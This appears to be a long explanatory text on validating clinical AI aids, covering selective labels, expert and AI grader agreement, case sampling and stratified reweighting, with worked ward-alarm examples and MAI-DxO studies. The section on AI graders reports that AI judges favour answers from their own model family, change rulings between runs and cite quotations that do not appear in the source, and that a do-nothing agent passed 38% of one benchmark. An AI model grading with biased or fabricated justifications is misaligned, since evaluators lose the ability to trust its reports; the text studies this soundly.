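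Missing outcomes can make a test less precise and, worse, reverse a model's ranking of who is in danger. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and 50 of them have heart disease that the ECG doesn't show. Alarming symptoms lead doctors to test 40 of those 50, along with 20 of the other 950. Two-thirds of the tested patients therefore have the disease.

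Suppose another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, 300 of them have the disease, and doctors test 900 of the 1,000 regardless of symptoms. About 30% of those tested have the disease. A model that sees only the ECG and is trained on tested patients will predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. But among untested patients, the disease is present in about 1% of those with a normal ECG and 30% of those with an abnormal one. Evaluating the model on tested patients held out from training would not expose the error, because the same pattern holds among them.

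Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in real data. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would then have a stent or bypass operation. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting death and other serious cardiovascular events within 30 days.

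The two sets of scores are for different outcomes, so the size of the drop means little. Some of the later events may also have been unrelated to a missed heart condition. A second experiment is more convincing because it used the same untested patients and outcome throughout and changed only what the models were trained to predict. A model trained to recognise blocked arteries, which usually alter the ECG, scored 0.709. A model trained to recognise unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310, and the patients it rated safest had the most events.

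Statistical corrections help only if testers know why outcomes were recorded for some people and not others. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not prevent the reversal, but reweighting by everything that had influenced the doctors did. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Testers can calculate a single figure for performance if the recorded data account for the selection and every kind of person had some chance of being selected. If the decision-maker also relied on unrecorded information, testers may be able to calculate only a range.

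A range can still be useful. Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients for a condition and find 30 cases, of which an aid flagged 27. The aid flagged none of the 700 untested patients. If none of them has the condition, the aid's sensitivity is 90%, but if 30 of them do, it is 45%. Testing a random 100 of the 700 would narrow the range, but even if none of the 100 had the condition, the other 600 could plausibly include about 20 cases, so sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Extra tests cost money, so it matters whom to test. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a way to rank groups of people by how much each extra outcome would reduce uncertainty about severe losses, relative to its cost.

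Some outcomes can never be known. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient they expect not to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody can check whether the doctors were right. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the outcome was unknown for 1,429 of 2,497 patients because of this or another terminal event, such as organ failure. A model trained with all these deaths labelled as failures to recover will largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

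Shen and colleagues scored their models separately on two groups of patients, using actual outcomes where these were known and the average of three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery where they were hidden. Two of the models had almost the same AUROC on known outcomes, 0.882 and 0.884. On patients with hidden outcomes, the first model's probabilities differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points and the second's by 5. However, the second model's probabilities were much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts may also share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a model is right. Still, the comparison shows that one can learn very little from AUROC on known outcomes about the probabilities a family would hear for a patient whose treatment is in question.

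### Why more records of the same kind don't help

A developer may hope that a larger dataset will make up for a poor reference answer. Mukundan and colleagues give a short argument that it cannot. Let *o* stand for everything in the records and *z* for the property nobody recorded, such as whether a patient really deteriorated. Let p(o) be how often each record occurs and q(z | o) be how likely each value of *z* is, given a record. Any proposed account of how the two go together has the form

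P(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Adding up P(o, z) over all values of *z* always gives p(o), because q(z | o) sums to 1 for each record. The account therefore fits the records perfectly whatever someone assumes about q, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

The 80 transfers among 5,000 patients are compatible with all three accounts below, and with many others.

| Account | Deteriorations among the 80 patients transferred | Deteriorations among the 4,920 others | Share of deteriorations found by a model that predicts transfer perfectly |
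|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients deteriorate on the ward without a transfer | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Every deterioration leads to a transfer, and nothing else does | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Most patients who deteriorate never leave the ward | 40 | 160 | 20% |

If the hospital collected ten times as many records, the patient counts in the table would grow tenfold and the percentages would stay the same. The estimate of how often transfers happen would be more precise, but that was never in doubt. The data would still not include which patients deteriorated.

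To choose between the accounts, the hospital needs either a different kind of evidence or an assumption it can defend. Blind chart review is one option, but the sample needs planning. If 40 of the 4,920 patients who stayed on the ward deteriorated, a random sample of 200 charts would include only one or two of those 40 on average. Reviewers could instead read a larger share of the charts with worrying vital signs, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

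If the uncertainty remains, Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the planned action would be justified across the whole range of possible values. A hospital might accept an alarm that could be detecting anywhere from 20% to 100% of deteriorations if it only adds a reminder to existing checks, but the hospital could hardly use the same alarm to decide which patients no longer need checks.

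### Agreement between expert graders

An aid's free-text advice often has no recorded outcome to compare it with, so experts grade the answers. Testers then need to know whether another expert would have given the same grades.

Percentage agreement can be misleading. Suppose two doctors each judge 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both call 91 safe and 1 unsafe, and each calls 4 answers unsafe that the other calls safe. They agree on 92% of the answers. But each calls 95% of the answers safe, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

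Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The doctors agreed on 92% of the answers, but chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If each doctor had called half the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the doctors agreed on only 1 of the 9 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

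Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the grades are the same. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants said whether each AI answer would have influenced their own decision. All the raters agreed in 91.7% of cases, yet kappa was −0.028, slightly worse than chance, because the grades varied so little. Testers should therefore publish the counts along with kappa, and include enough bad answers to test whether graders can recognise them.

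Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, sets out which measure suits which design:

| Graders and scale | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The same two graders for every answer, with categories such as safe or unsafe | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two graders for every answer, with an ordered scale such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily |
| Three or more grades for every answer, with unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
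| Three or more grades for every answer on an ordered scale, or any design with missing grades | Krippendorff's alpha |

The choice of agreement statistic can change how a result looks. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* had experts rate AI advice on pregnancy and contraception for women with rheumatic diseases. The experts' agreement on clinical safety, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.049 for Gemini's answers, 0.015 for Grok's and −0.027 for DeepSeek's. Fleiss' kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as just as much a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, so the experts may have agreed more closely than these figures suggest. Still, kappas this low give little support for ranking the systems by safety.

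Caban proposes that agreement between graders should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha before anyone uses the grades to decide whether to deploy a system. The threshold is a convention, but his advice for when graders fall short of it is sensible. In a study he cites, three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health with an alpha of −0.203. He concludes that the testers had not defined clearly enough what they wanted rated, and that lowering the threshold would not help.

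Agreement also depends on who the graders are. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, five emergency specialists reading the same ECGs had a kappa of 0.399, and five trainee doctors had a kappa of 0.086. Reference answers set by majority vote would have hidden the disagreement in either group. It is better to keep the individual grades and report the aid's score separately for cases on which the experts agreed and cases on which they didn't.

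### AI systems as graders

Expert time is expensive, so many testers now use AI systems to grade answers. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical language models that look up documents, such as clinical guidelines, before answering. Of the 94 studies that used human graders, only 26 (27.7%) reported how well the graders agreed. Of the 41 that used AI graders, only 15 (36.6%) reported any measure to control the graders' bias. Some of the other teams may have made these checks without reporting them, but readers of the 68 human-graded studies with no agreement figure cannot tell whether a difference between two models is larger than the difference between two graders.

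An AI grader may judge the same case differently when it is run again. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this with a method from military wargames, in which umpires rule on moves that have no correct answer. An AI judge set a target number for each of 378 scripted actions from nine runs of a simulated crisis, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein then ran the same judge again with the same rolls. When the judge started from a number in a rulebook and could adjust the ruling, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed between runs. When it chose the number freely, 14% to 16% changed.

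A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out in the overall pass rate, and the number of successes rose by only 8. A stable pass rate is not enough for a hospital that wants to know which kinds of advice are dangerous, because it needs the individual grades to be right. Epstein measured whether grades were stable, not whether they were correct, and has not yet shown that the same pattern holds when grading medical advice.

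Caban offers some evidence that AI graders are more dependable on facts stated in a paper than on questions that take judgment. He had three AI systems read 55 papers on AI evaluation and compared their answers with his own. The four raters' alpha was 0.834 when they identified which agreement measure each paper had used, but 0.536 when they judged whether the measure suited the study's design. The AI systems also had to quote the text that supported each answer, and 8% to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the paper. A grader's written reasons therefore don't prove that it based the grade on them.

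One remedy is to replace "Is this advice safe?" with narrower questions, such as "Does the answer tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance?" This should make grades more consistent, but a narrow rule can give the same wrong grade every time. Caban's example is a program that marks an answer about the capital of France as correct if it contains "Paris", so it would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". An easy check is to submit answers that ought to fail. Caban reports that on one benchmark of airline booking tasks, an AI agent that did nothing passed 38% of them.

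### Compounding errors and shared errors

Some evaluations automate several stages, with one AI system writing the cases, another playing the patient and a third grading the advice. Caban proposes that the validity of the whole evaluation is at most V1 × V2 × V3, where V1 is how well the generated cases match the intended ones, V2 is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V3 is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If the three values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the product is 0.42, even though no single value is below 0.70.

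Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem. The product is an estimate that assumes errors at different stages are independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Suppose each of three stages is sound for 900 of 1,000 cases. If the errors are independent, 729 cases are sound throughout. That number rises to 900 if the errors all fall on the same cases and drops to 700 if they never overlap. Testers should still check each stage against people or real data, because a good result at the last stage cannot correct bad cases at the first.

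A grader can also make the same errors as the aid it grades. Suppose an aid gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong, 10 of them because the aid learned an outdated drug dose. If the grader learned the same dose, it passes all 10. If it also catches 8 of the other 10 errors and passes every correct answer, it marks 92 answers as correct when only 80 are. Adding a second grader that learned the same dose would make the problem worse, because the two would agree on those 10 wrong answers and their kappa would make the grades seem reliable.

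Caban recommends using graders from at least two AI companies, because AI systems tend to favour answers from their own family of models. This helps only if the companies' systems don't make the same mistakes, but they may have learned from the same outdated web pages. Human experts who trained under an old guideline can share an error too. Testers can look for shared errors by planting wrong answers that contradict a source such as a current drug formulary and counting how many the graders catch.

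Testers should also have people recheck some of the answers that the grader passed. In the example, the grader failed 8 answers and passed 92. A tester who rechecked only the 8 failed answers would find that the grader was right about all of them, but a random 30 of the 92 passed answers would contain about four wrong ones.

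## Choosing test cases that cover the conditions of use

Even when the reference answers are sound, a score describes only the cases in the test. If a vendor tests the ward alarm on complete charts from weekday shifts, the hospital learns only how the alarm performs on charts like those. The alarm may perform differently at night, when fewer nurses are there to take readings. Testers can therefore treat content validity as a sampling problem.

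Evaluators first write down the domain of use, meaning the patients, wards, hours and equipment that the claim covers. They then list the factors that make cases in that domain easier or harder, choose cases that vary on each factor, and record what they left out and why. Some of this requires decisions that no dataset can settle. For example, a hospital has to decide whether to use an alarm for dying patients who have declined emergency treatment.

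### What makes a situation difficult

Nuclear engineers cannot stage every possible accident, so they have had to work out how to choose which ones to stage. O'Hara and Wachtel sample along three dimensions (plant conditions, personnel tasks and situational factors) and warn that the list is incomplete and the dimensions overlap.

Plant conditions include normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a defined set of events, its design basis, which generally assumes a single failure. In practice several things often fail together, so O'Hara and Wachtel consider a test limited to design-basis accidents a biased sample and want tests to include multiple failures beyond the design basis. Testers can find plausible combinations of failures in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates what could go wrong and how likely it is.

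The crew's tasks include following written procedures, coordinating with colleagues outside the control room, and handling problems that no procedure fits. For those problems, the crew must weigh contradictory evidence, test explanations and make its own plan. An aid could easily help with one kind of task and hinder another.

Situational factors are circumstances known to strain people, such as tiredness, a sudden change in workload, a second fault during the first, or having to take over from an automatic system. O'Hara and Wachtel add "error-forcing contexts", situations designed to provoke mistakes. Testers use them to check whether the whole system can tolerate a mistake and whether the crew can recover from it.

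| Dimension | In a control room | For the ward alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant conditions | Single failures, multiple failures, accidents outside the design basis | Sudden collapses, slow declines and rare conditions; missing oxygen readings; blood results that arrive hours late |
| Personnel tasks | Following procedures, coordinating with staff elsewhere, diagnosing unfamiliar faults | Answering an alert by the hospital's protocol, phoning a doctor in another building, deciding what to do when the alarm shows 3% and the patient looks ill |
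| Situational factors | Fatigue, changes in workload, a second fault | Night staffing, shift handover, a second patient deteriorating during an emergency |
| Situations built to provoke errors | A correct reading that invites the wrong conclusion, as at Three Mile Island | A low percentage calculated from old readings but displayed as if it were current |

The sample should also include quiet situations. O'Hara and Wachtel point out that serious incidents typically build up slowly from small human and machine failures. When equipment is reliable, operators also find real failures harder to believe and may blame a badly calibrated instrument. A nurse may likewise blame a strange reading on a loose sensor. Goals can also conflict. O'Hara and Wachtel cite an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where keeping up power production competed with safety. A nurse who is late with the medication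 round faces a smaller version of that conflict at every alert.

Testers need to take care over how they create difficult conditions. Deleting random readings from complete charts is a poor test of missing data, because nurses usually take fewer readings from patients who look well, so a gap in a real chart carries information that a random gap does not. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contains a similar warning about image recognition, where simple alterations to a picture often fail to capture real changes such as different weather. Charts with real gaps are better, and testers can keep artificial gaps for combinations too rare to find in the records.

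It also helps to vary how much information the test cases contain. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses of real emergency patients at three moments, from first assessment to admission. Testers could run the ward alarm on each patient's chart as it stood 12 hours, 6 hours and 1 hour before the emergency. An alarm that does well only in the last hour would leave nurses little time to act.

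### Combining conditions into cases

A realistic case combines several conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three states of the data (complete, missing or late), three kinds of patient (stable, slowly declining or suddenly collapsing), three shifts and three levels of workload give 81 combinations. Software testers often cover only every pair of conditions, which here takes nine carefully chosen cases. Those nine would reveal a problem that always occurs when data arrive late on the night shift, but they could miss one that also requires a slowly declining patient. They are also far too few to estimate how often problems occur.

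Multiplying the probabilities of individual conditions is a risky way to rule out a combination as too rare to test, because the conditions may not be independent. If oxygen readings are missing 5% of the time and blood results are late 4% of the time, the two problems coincide 0.2% of the time if they are independent. If one network fault causes both, they could coincide up to 4% of the time.

O'Hara and Wachtel ask testers to define each scenario precisely, including how it starts, what events occur and what triggers them, whom the crew must contact and when the scenario ends. Otherwise, two crews may face different problems under the same scenario name. Testers should be just as specific when they record what they left out. A hospital can tell which conditions were not tested from "no patients under 18, no network outages and no patients within an hour of surgery", but not from "a broad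 range of patients".

### Asking experts to rate the content

Testers often ask a panel of experts whether the proposed cases belong in the test. The psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple measure of their agreement in 1975. Each expert says whether an item is essential, and the content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio runs from −1, when nobody does, to 1, when everybody does, and is 0 when exactly half do. If 9 of 10 experts call night staffing essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5, or 0.8. Lawshe's published minimum for a panel of ten was 0.62. Eight experts give only 0.6, so nine have to agree.

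Health researchers often use the item-level content validity index (I-CVI) instead. Experts rate each item's relevance, usually from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. If 7 of 8 experts rate late blood results 3 or 4, the index is 0.875, which is above the usual threshold of 0.78. If only 6 did, the index would be 0.75 and the item would fail.

Both measures can mislead. If eight experts rated items by tossing coins, each item would have a 3.5% chance of passing the I-CVI threshold, so about two items in a list of 60 would pass by luck. A greater danger in safety work is that panels may reject rare conditions. Suppose 4 of 10 experts rate adrenal crisis, a dangerous and uncommon shortage of the hormone cortisol, as essential. Its ratio is −0.2, and a tester who applied the cutoff mechanically would drop it. But those four experts may be the only ones who have seen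 a case. When an item gets a low rating, it is better to ask the experts why they disagree than to delete it on that basis.

### Conditions nobody listed

Experts can rate only the conditions on the list. Suppose ten experts rate 30 conditions and unanimously call every one essential, so every ratio is 1.0. If the list omits a bed swap that leaves one patient's readings on another patient's screen, no calculation from the ratings can reveal the omission. Adding ten more experts from the same wards probably wouldn't help, because they would have had much the same experience.

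It helps to assign some people to find fault with the list of test cases. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing AI advice. First, a panel of two subject specialists, two representatives of affected people and two ethical or institutional reviewers writes down which responses are acceptable. A second team then tries to break those rules with missing information, changed deadlines, conflicts of authority and actions the panel had not considered. Piran has yet to validate the full method, but using a second team is easy to apply to choosing test cases. Incident reports, equipment fault logs and complaints are also valuable because they record what happened, including events nobody expected.

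Two teams working separately can also estimate how many conditions both have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team lists 20 conditions, the other lists 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the teams have found 25 conditions. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30, so about five are still missing. The estimate assumes that what one team misses doesn't depend on what the other misses, and that every condition is equally easy to think of. Neither assumption is likely to be true. Both teams will tend to overlook obscure conditions, so the real number missing is probably higher.

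The National Academies recommend analyzing both the setting and how the collected data vary. Even so, they expect developers to have trouble anticipating new conditions, so some will appear only after a hospital starts using the aid.

### How the case mix changes a score

Emergencies are rare on the ward, so a test that draws patients at random contains few of them. Testers often add more, which is sensible, but it changes what some of the scores mean. The share of warnings that are right depends on how many patients are really in danger:

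share right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of patients who will soon need emergency care. The ward alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which gives these results for every 1,000 patients:

| Patients who will need emergency care | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
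| 500 (half) | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 (2%, as on this ward) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The alarm is the same in every row. A vendor whose test set was half emergencies could truthfully report that 89% of warnings were right, but nurses on the ward would find that six out of seven were false. A hospital should therefore ask what proportion of the test patients had the condition before interpreting such a figure.

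Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on p in this way, but they depend on which patients are in each group. If the patients without emergencies are mostly healthy people waiting for minor surgery, the alarm will rarely go off for them and its specificity will look excellent. Frail patients with chronic lung disease are a harder test, because their ordinary readings can resemble those seen in an emergency.

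### Including the aid's mistakes

When nurses take part in the test, testers have to choose cases that vary in how well the alarm performs as well as in the patients' conditions. In some cases the alarm should be helpful, such as when it shows a 60% risk for a patient who is about to collapse. In others it should show a figure so close to the threshold that it offers little guidance. Some cases should be badly misleading, with the alarm showing a 1% risk for a patient in serious danger. Testers cannot work out how nurses will respond to a badly misleading figure from how they respond to a helpful one.

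A random sample will rarely include an emergency that the alarm missed. The alarm misses an emergency in 4 of every 1,000 patients, so about 85% of random sets of 40 charts would contain no such case. Testers could run a careful trial with one of those sets and learn nothing about what nurses do when the alarm fails to warn them.

Adding difficult cases solves that problem but means that the average score no longer describes the ward. Suppose a trial uses equal numbers of cases where the alarm does well, poorly and badly, with the following results:

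| How the alarm does | Share of test cases | Share of ward patients | Nurses right without the alarm | Nurses right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | One third | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Poorly | One third | 8% | 80% | 80% |
| Badly | One third | 2% | 80% | 50% |

The alarm lowers the nurses' score from 82% to 75% when every test case counts equally, but raises it from 84.5% to 92.9% when cases are weighted by how often each situation occurs on the ward. A hospital that saw only the unweighted scores might reject a useful alarm, while one that saw only the weighted scores might never find out that nurses do much worse when the alarm is badly wrong.

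The severity of mistakes matters as well as their frequency. For every 1,000 ward patients, nurses with the alarm get 90 more decisions right where it does well and 6 more wrong where it does badly. If each of those 6 mistakes does more than 15 times as much harm as each of the 90 mistakes the alarm prevents, the alarm does more harm than good. This is quite possible if most of the 90 would have been unnecessary calls to a doctor and the 6 involved patients in danger.

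### Reporting by stratum and reweighting

The best way to get the benefits of both kinds of sample is to divide the cases into groups, called strata, and report each group's result separately. Testers can include plenty of difficult cases and then calculate an overall figure for a particular ward by weighting each stratum by its share of that ward's patients:

overall score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

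where s is the score in a stratum, w is that stratum's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a test of the alarm includes 100 emergencies, of which 80 are sudden collapses and 20 are slow declines. The alarm catches 76 of the collapses (95%) and 14 of the declines (70%), so its sensitivity in the test is 90%. But on the ward, 60% of emergencies are slow declines. Reweighted to match the ward's mix, the alarm's sensitivity is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, or 80%.

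Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for the original 90% but about 6 for the reweighted figure, because the reweighted figure depends heavily on only 20 slow declines. If the testers had used 50 cases of each kind, the standard error would have been about 4. Deciding the strata before collecting the cases therefore gives a more precise estimate than correcting a lopsided sample afterwards. If the test had included no slow declines, reweighting could not have corrected for their absence.

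The weights are uncertain and may change with the season or the hospital. The National Academies propose that public datasets for safety-critical AI divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk (probability multiplied by harm) below a chosen limit across a range of possible scenario mixes. Testers can similarly calculate an alarm's sensitivity across a range of mixes. If slow declines could make up anywhere from 40% to 80% of emergencies, the alarm's sensitivity could be anywhere from 85% down to 75%, before allowing for sampling error. Whether it meets a hospital's requirement of at least 80% therefore depends on that hospital's patients.

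Reweighting can adjust the results for the trial's high share of patients in danger, but it can't correct for how that share affects nurses' behaviour. Nurses who notice that half the patients in a trial are in danger will probably be more alert than nurses on a ward where one in 50 is. Hiding the difficult cases among many routine ones would partly solve this problem, but it makes the trial longer. The number of trouble-free cases needed to rule out a rare failure is a separate question about the standard for passing.

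### Hard cases and ordinary cases in a test of AI diagnosis

Microsoft's tests of its Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) show how much the choice of cases can matter. The system prompts a language model to act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 consecutive teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2017.

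Earlier tests often gave the AI a complete summary of the case. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid what was wrong with this: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." In the new test, the doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. One language model has the case file and reveals a finding only on request, and another grades the final diagnosis. The new test therefore includes deciding what to find out next, a task the older tests omitted.

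The most accurate version of the system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one generalist doctors, working without reference materials on the 56 most recent cases, averaged 20%. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their case mix does not match real use. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure false positives. It would not have penalized a system that suspected a serious disease in everyone, although in a real clinic such a system would send many healthy people for needless biopsies.

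The test also left out missing information. At first, the model holding the file replied "Not Available" when someone asked for a result that the journal had not printed. This reply hinted that the question was irrelevant, so the researchers had the model invent a plausible result instead. That was a reasonable fix, but it excluded unavailable tests and late results, which are both common on a real ward.

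In October 2026 Microsoft AI published a larger study in *Science*, which it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. It added 325 cases from a database of emergency department visits and let the doctors use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors | Difference |
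|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 points |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 points |

The AI system scored much higher than the doctors on both sets of cases, but its lead was about 14 points smaller on the more ordinary ones, mainly because the doctors did better on them. Someone who knew only the journal result would have overestimated the system's advantage in an emergency department.

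Even the emergency cases are a selected group. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), they came from a set of 488 admitted patients, with the other 163 reserved for development. The set included only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. It therefore excludes some of the sickest patients and everyone the emergency department examined and sent home.

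The case mix also affects whether the panel of simulated doctors seems worthwhile. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that the panel raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.5, from 72% to almost 87% on the journal cases. On the emergency cases, the model scored about 85% with or without the panel. Pooling the two sets would show a gain of about 7 points, which is wrong for both. Microsoft attributes the difference to gains shrinking as scores approach the maximum. That maximum may be well below 100% because some reference answers were wrong. Libnanews reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected 13 of the diagnoses.

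A hospital could reweight these results if it knew how many of its admitted patients resembled the cases in each set, but it could not do this for patients who go home, because neither set includes any. Lapid reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess will next test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms, where many people turn out to have nothing seriously wrong.

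## Choosing realistic users, tasks and working conditions

Once testers have chosen the cases, they have to decide who will work through them, on what equipment and under what pressure. A nurse reading charts in a quiet room may behave quite differently from the same nurse on a ward at four in the morning, so these choices largely determine a test's ecological validity. For the ward alarm, at least seven things could differ:

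| Element | On the ward | In a convenient test | How the difference can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Night staff, some from an agency | Keen volunteers from the day shift | Volunteers may use the alarm more skilfully |
| Interface | A percentage in the corner of a crowded screen | A percentage in large type beside each chart | Nurses in the test notice every alert |
| Information | The nurse can see, touch and question the patient | A chart | Nurses may lean on the alarm because they have little else |
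| Time pressure | Minutes | As long as the nurse likes | Decisions in the test are more careful |
| Competing work | Seven other patients and a ringing phone | None | The test misses delays |
| Training | A short online course, months ago | A briefing from the developer that morning | Nurses in the test remember the alarm's weaknesses |
| Consequences | A patient may die, or a doctor may resent a needless call | A small payment | Calling a doctor costs nothing |

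How closely a test must match the ward depends on the claim being tested. A quiet room is enough for testing whether nurses understand what "30%" means. But a test of whether they call a doctor sooner needs to include their competing work, because that work is a likely cause of delay.

Evaluators can easily overlook the pace of alerts. Suppose each nurse looks after 8 patients, and the alarm's usual rates apply to each patient on each shift. The nurse will get about one alert a shift, and a genuine one about once every 8 shifts. In an hour-long test with 40 charts, half of them emergencies, the same nurse will get 2 false alerts and 16 genuine ones, as many genuine alerts as in 125 shifts on the ward. By the end of the hour the nurse has good reason to trust the alarm, whereas a nurse on the ward has mostly seen false alerts.

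### Copying the workplace

O'Hara and Wachtel judge how well a simulator represents a nuclear control room by three properties:

- Completeness is how much of the equipment the simulator includes. A test of the alarm's screen that leaves out the phone nurses use to call a doctor is incomplete.
- Physical fidelity is how closely the displays, alarms and controls match the real ones in appearance and layout.
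- Functional fidelity is how closely the simulator behaves like the real system, including how the plant responds to the crew and how operators move between displays. For the ward alarm, the percentage should change as new readings arrive, and a simulated patient who receives fluids should respond as a real one would.

Paper charts have almost no functional fidelity. A nurse who doubts the alarm would normally take another blood pressure reading or look at the patient, and a paper chart allows neither. Such a test removes the nurse's best means of catching the alarm's mistakes, so it could underestimate how well the nurse and alarm perform together.

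Realistic simulation is expensive. O'Hara and Wachtel want a highly realistic main control room but accept simpler versions of equipment elsewhere in the plant. How simple these can be depends on how much the actions performed there matter to safety, how complex the actions are, and how much the test depends on their timing. A hospital could likewise reproduce the nurses' station in detail and have a tester play the doctor over the phone, provided the tester takes as long to answer as real doctors do.

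### Choosing the participants

O'Hara and Wachtel recommend a sample of operators who differ in whatever is likely to affect performance, such as experience, and crews with the usual mix of roles. They warn against using engineers or instructors in place of operators, and against using only senior operators, only volunteers, or crews with a good reputation. They would also exclude people who took part in earlier evaluations and members of the design organisation. An engineer who built a hospital ward alarm, for example, knows better than a night nurse when it tends to fail.

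Suppose 50 of a hospital's 200 ward nurses volunteer for a trial, mostly those who like new technology. They act on 90% of genuine alerts, but the other 150 nurses would act on only 60%. The trial would therefore give a rate of 90%, when the rate across all 200 nurses would be 67.5%. Testing all 50 volunteers instead of 20 would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the bias. The hospital could avoid most of this bias by choosing nurses at random from the staff list and giving them paid time to take part.

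Training can also distort a result. O'Hara and Wachtel want participants to receive training very similar to what plant staff will get. Participants with too little training learn the system during the test, so their scores improve as it goes on for reasons unrelated to the design. The workforce may also change after the test, for instance if a plant requires different qualifications of its operators or a hospital starts to rely on agency nurses.

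What testers tell participants also matters, because a doctor who expects planted mistakes will look for them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment with 46 licensed physicians whose work included assessing skin conditions. The invitations sensibly presented the study as an evaluation of a decision-support tool and did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The participants were still volunteers who had accepted an emailed invitation.

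Most experiments on reliance use less suitable participants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad. Participants in 20 of the studies were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. About 45% of the studies used tasks outside the participants' expertise, and 7 simulated the AI. The most common subjects were education, business and leisure.

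Lay participants are the right choice if lay people will use the aid. Simulating the AI lets researchers decide exactly when the advice will be wrong, but invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those a real system makes. The review covered only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, so its percentages may not hold for other research on AI advice. Still, a hospital should not use a figure from these experiments to predict how often its nurses will follow a bad alert.

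### Pay and real consequences

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will die if they are wrong. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. They point out that money, rather than the stakes of the decision, can become the main motive. Researchers usually set the amount without explaining how they chose it. One study they quote paid $1 for taking part and a $2 bonus to encourage good performance.

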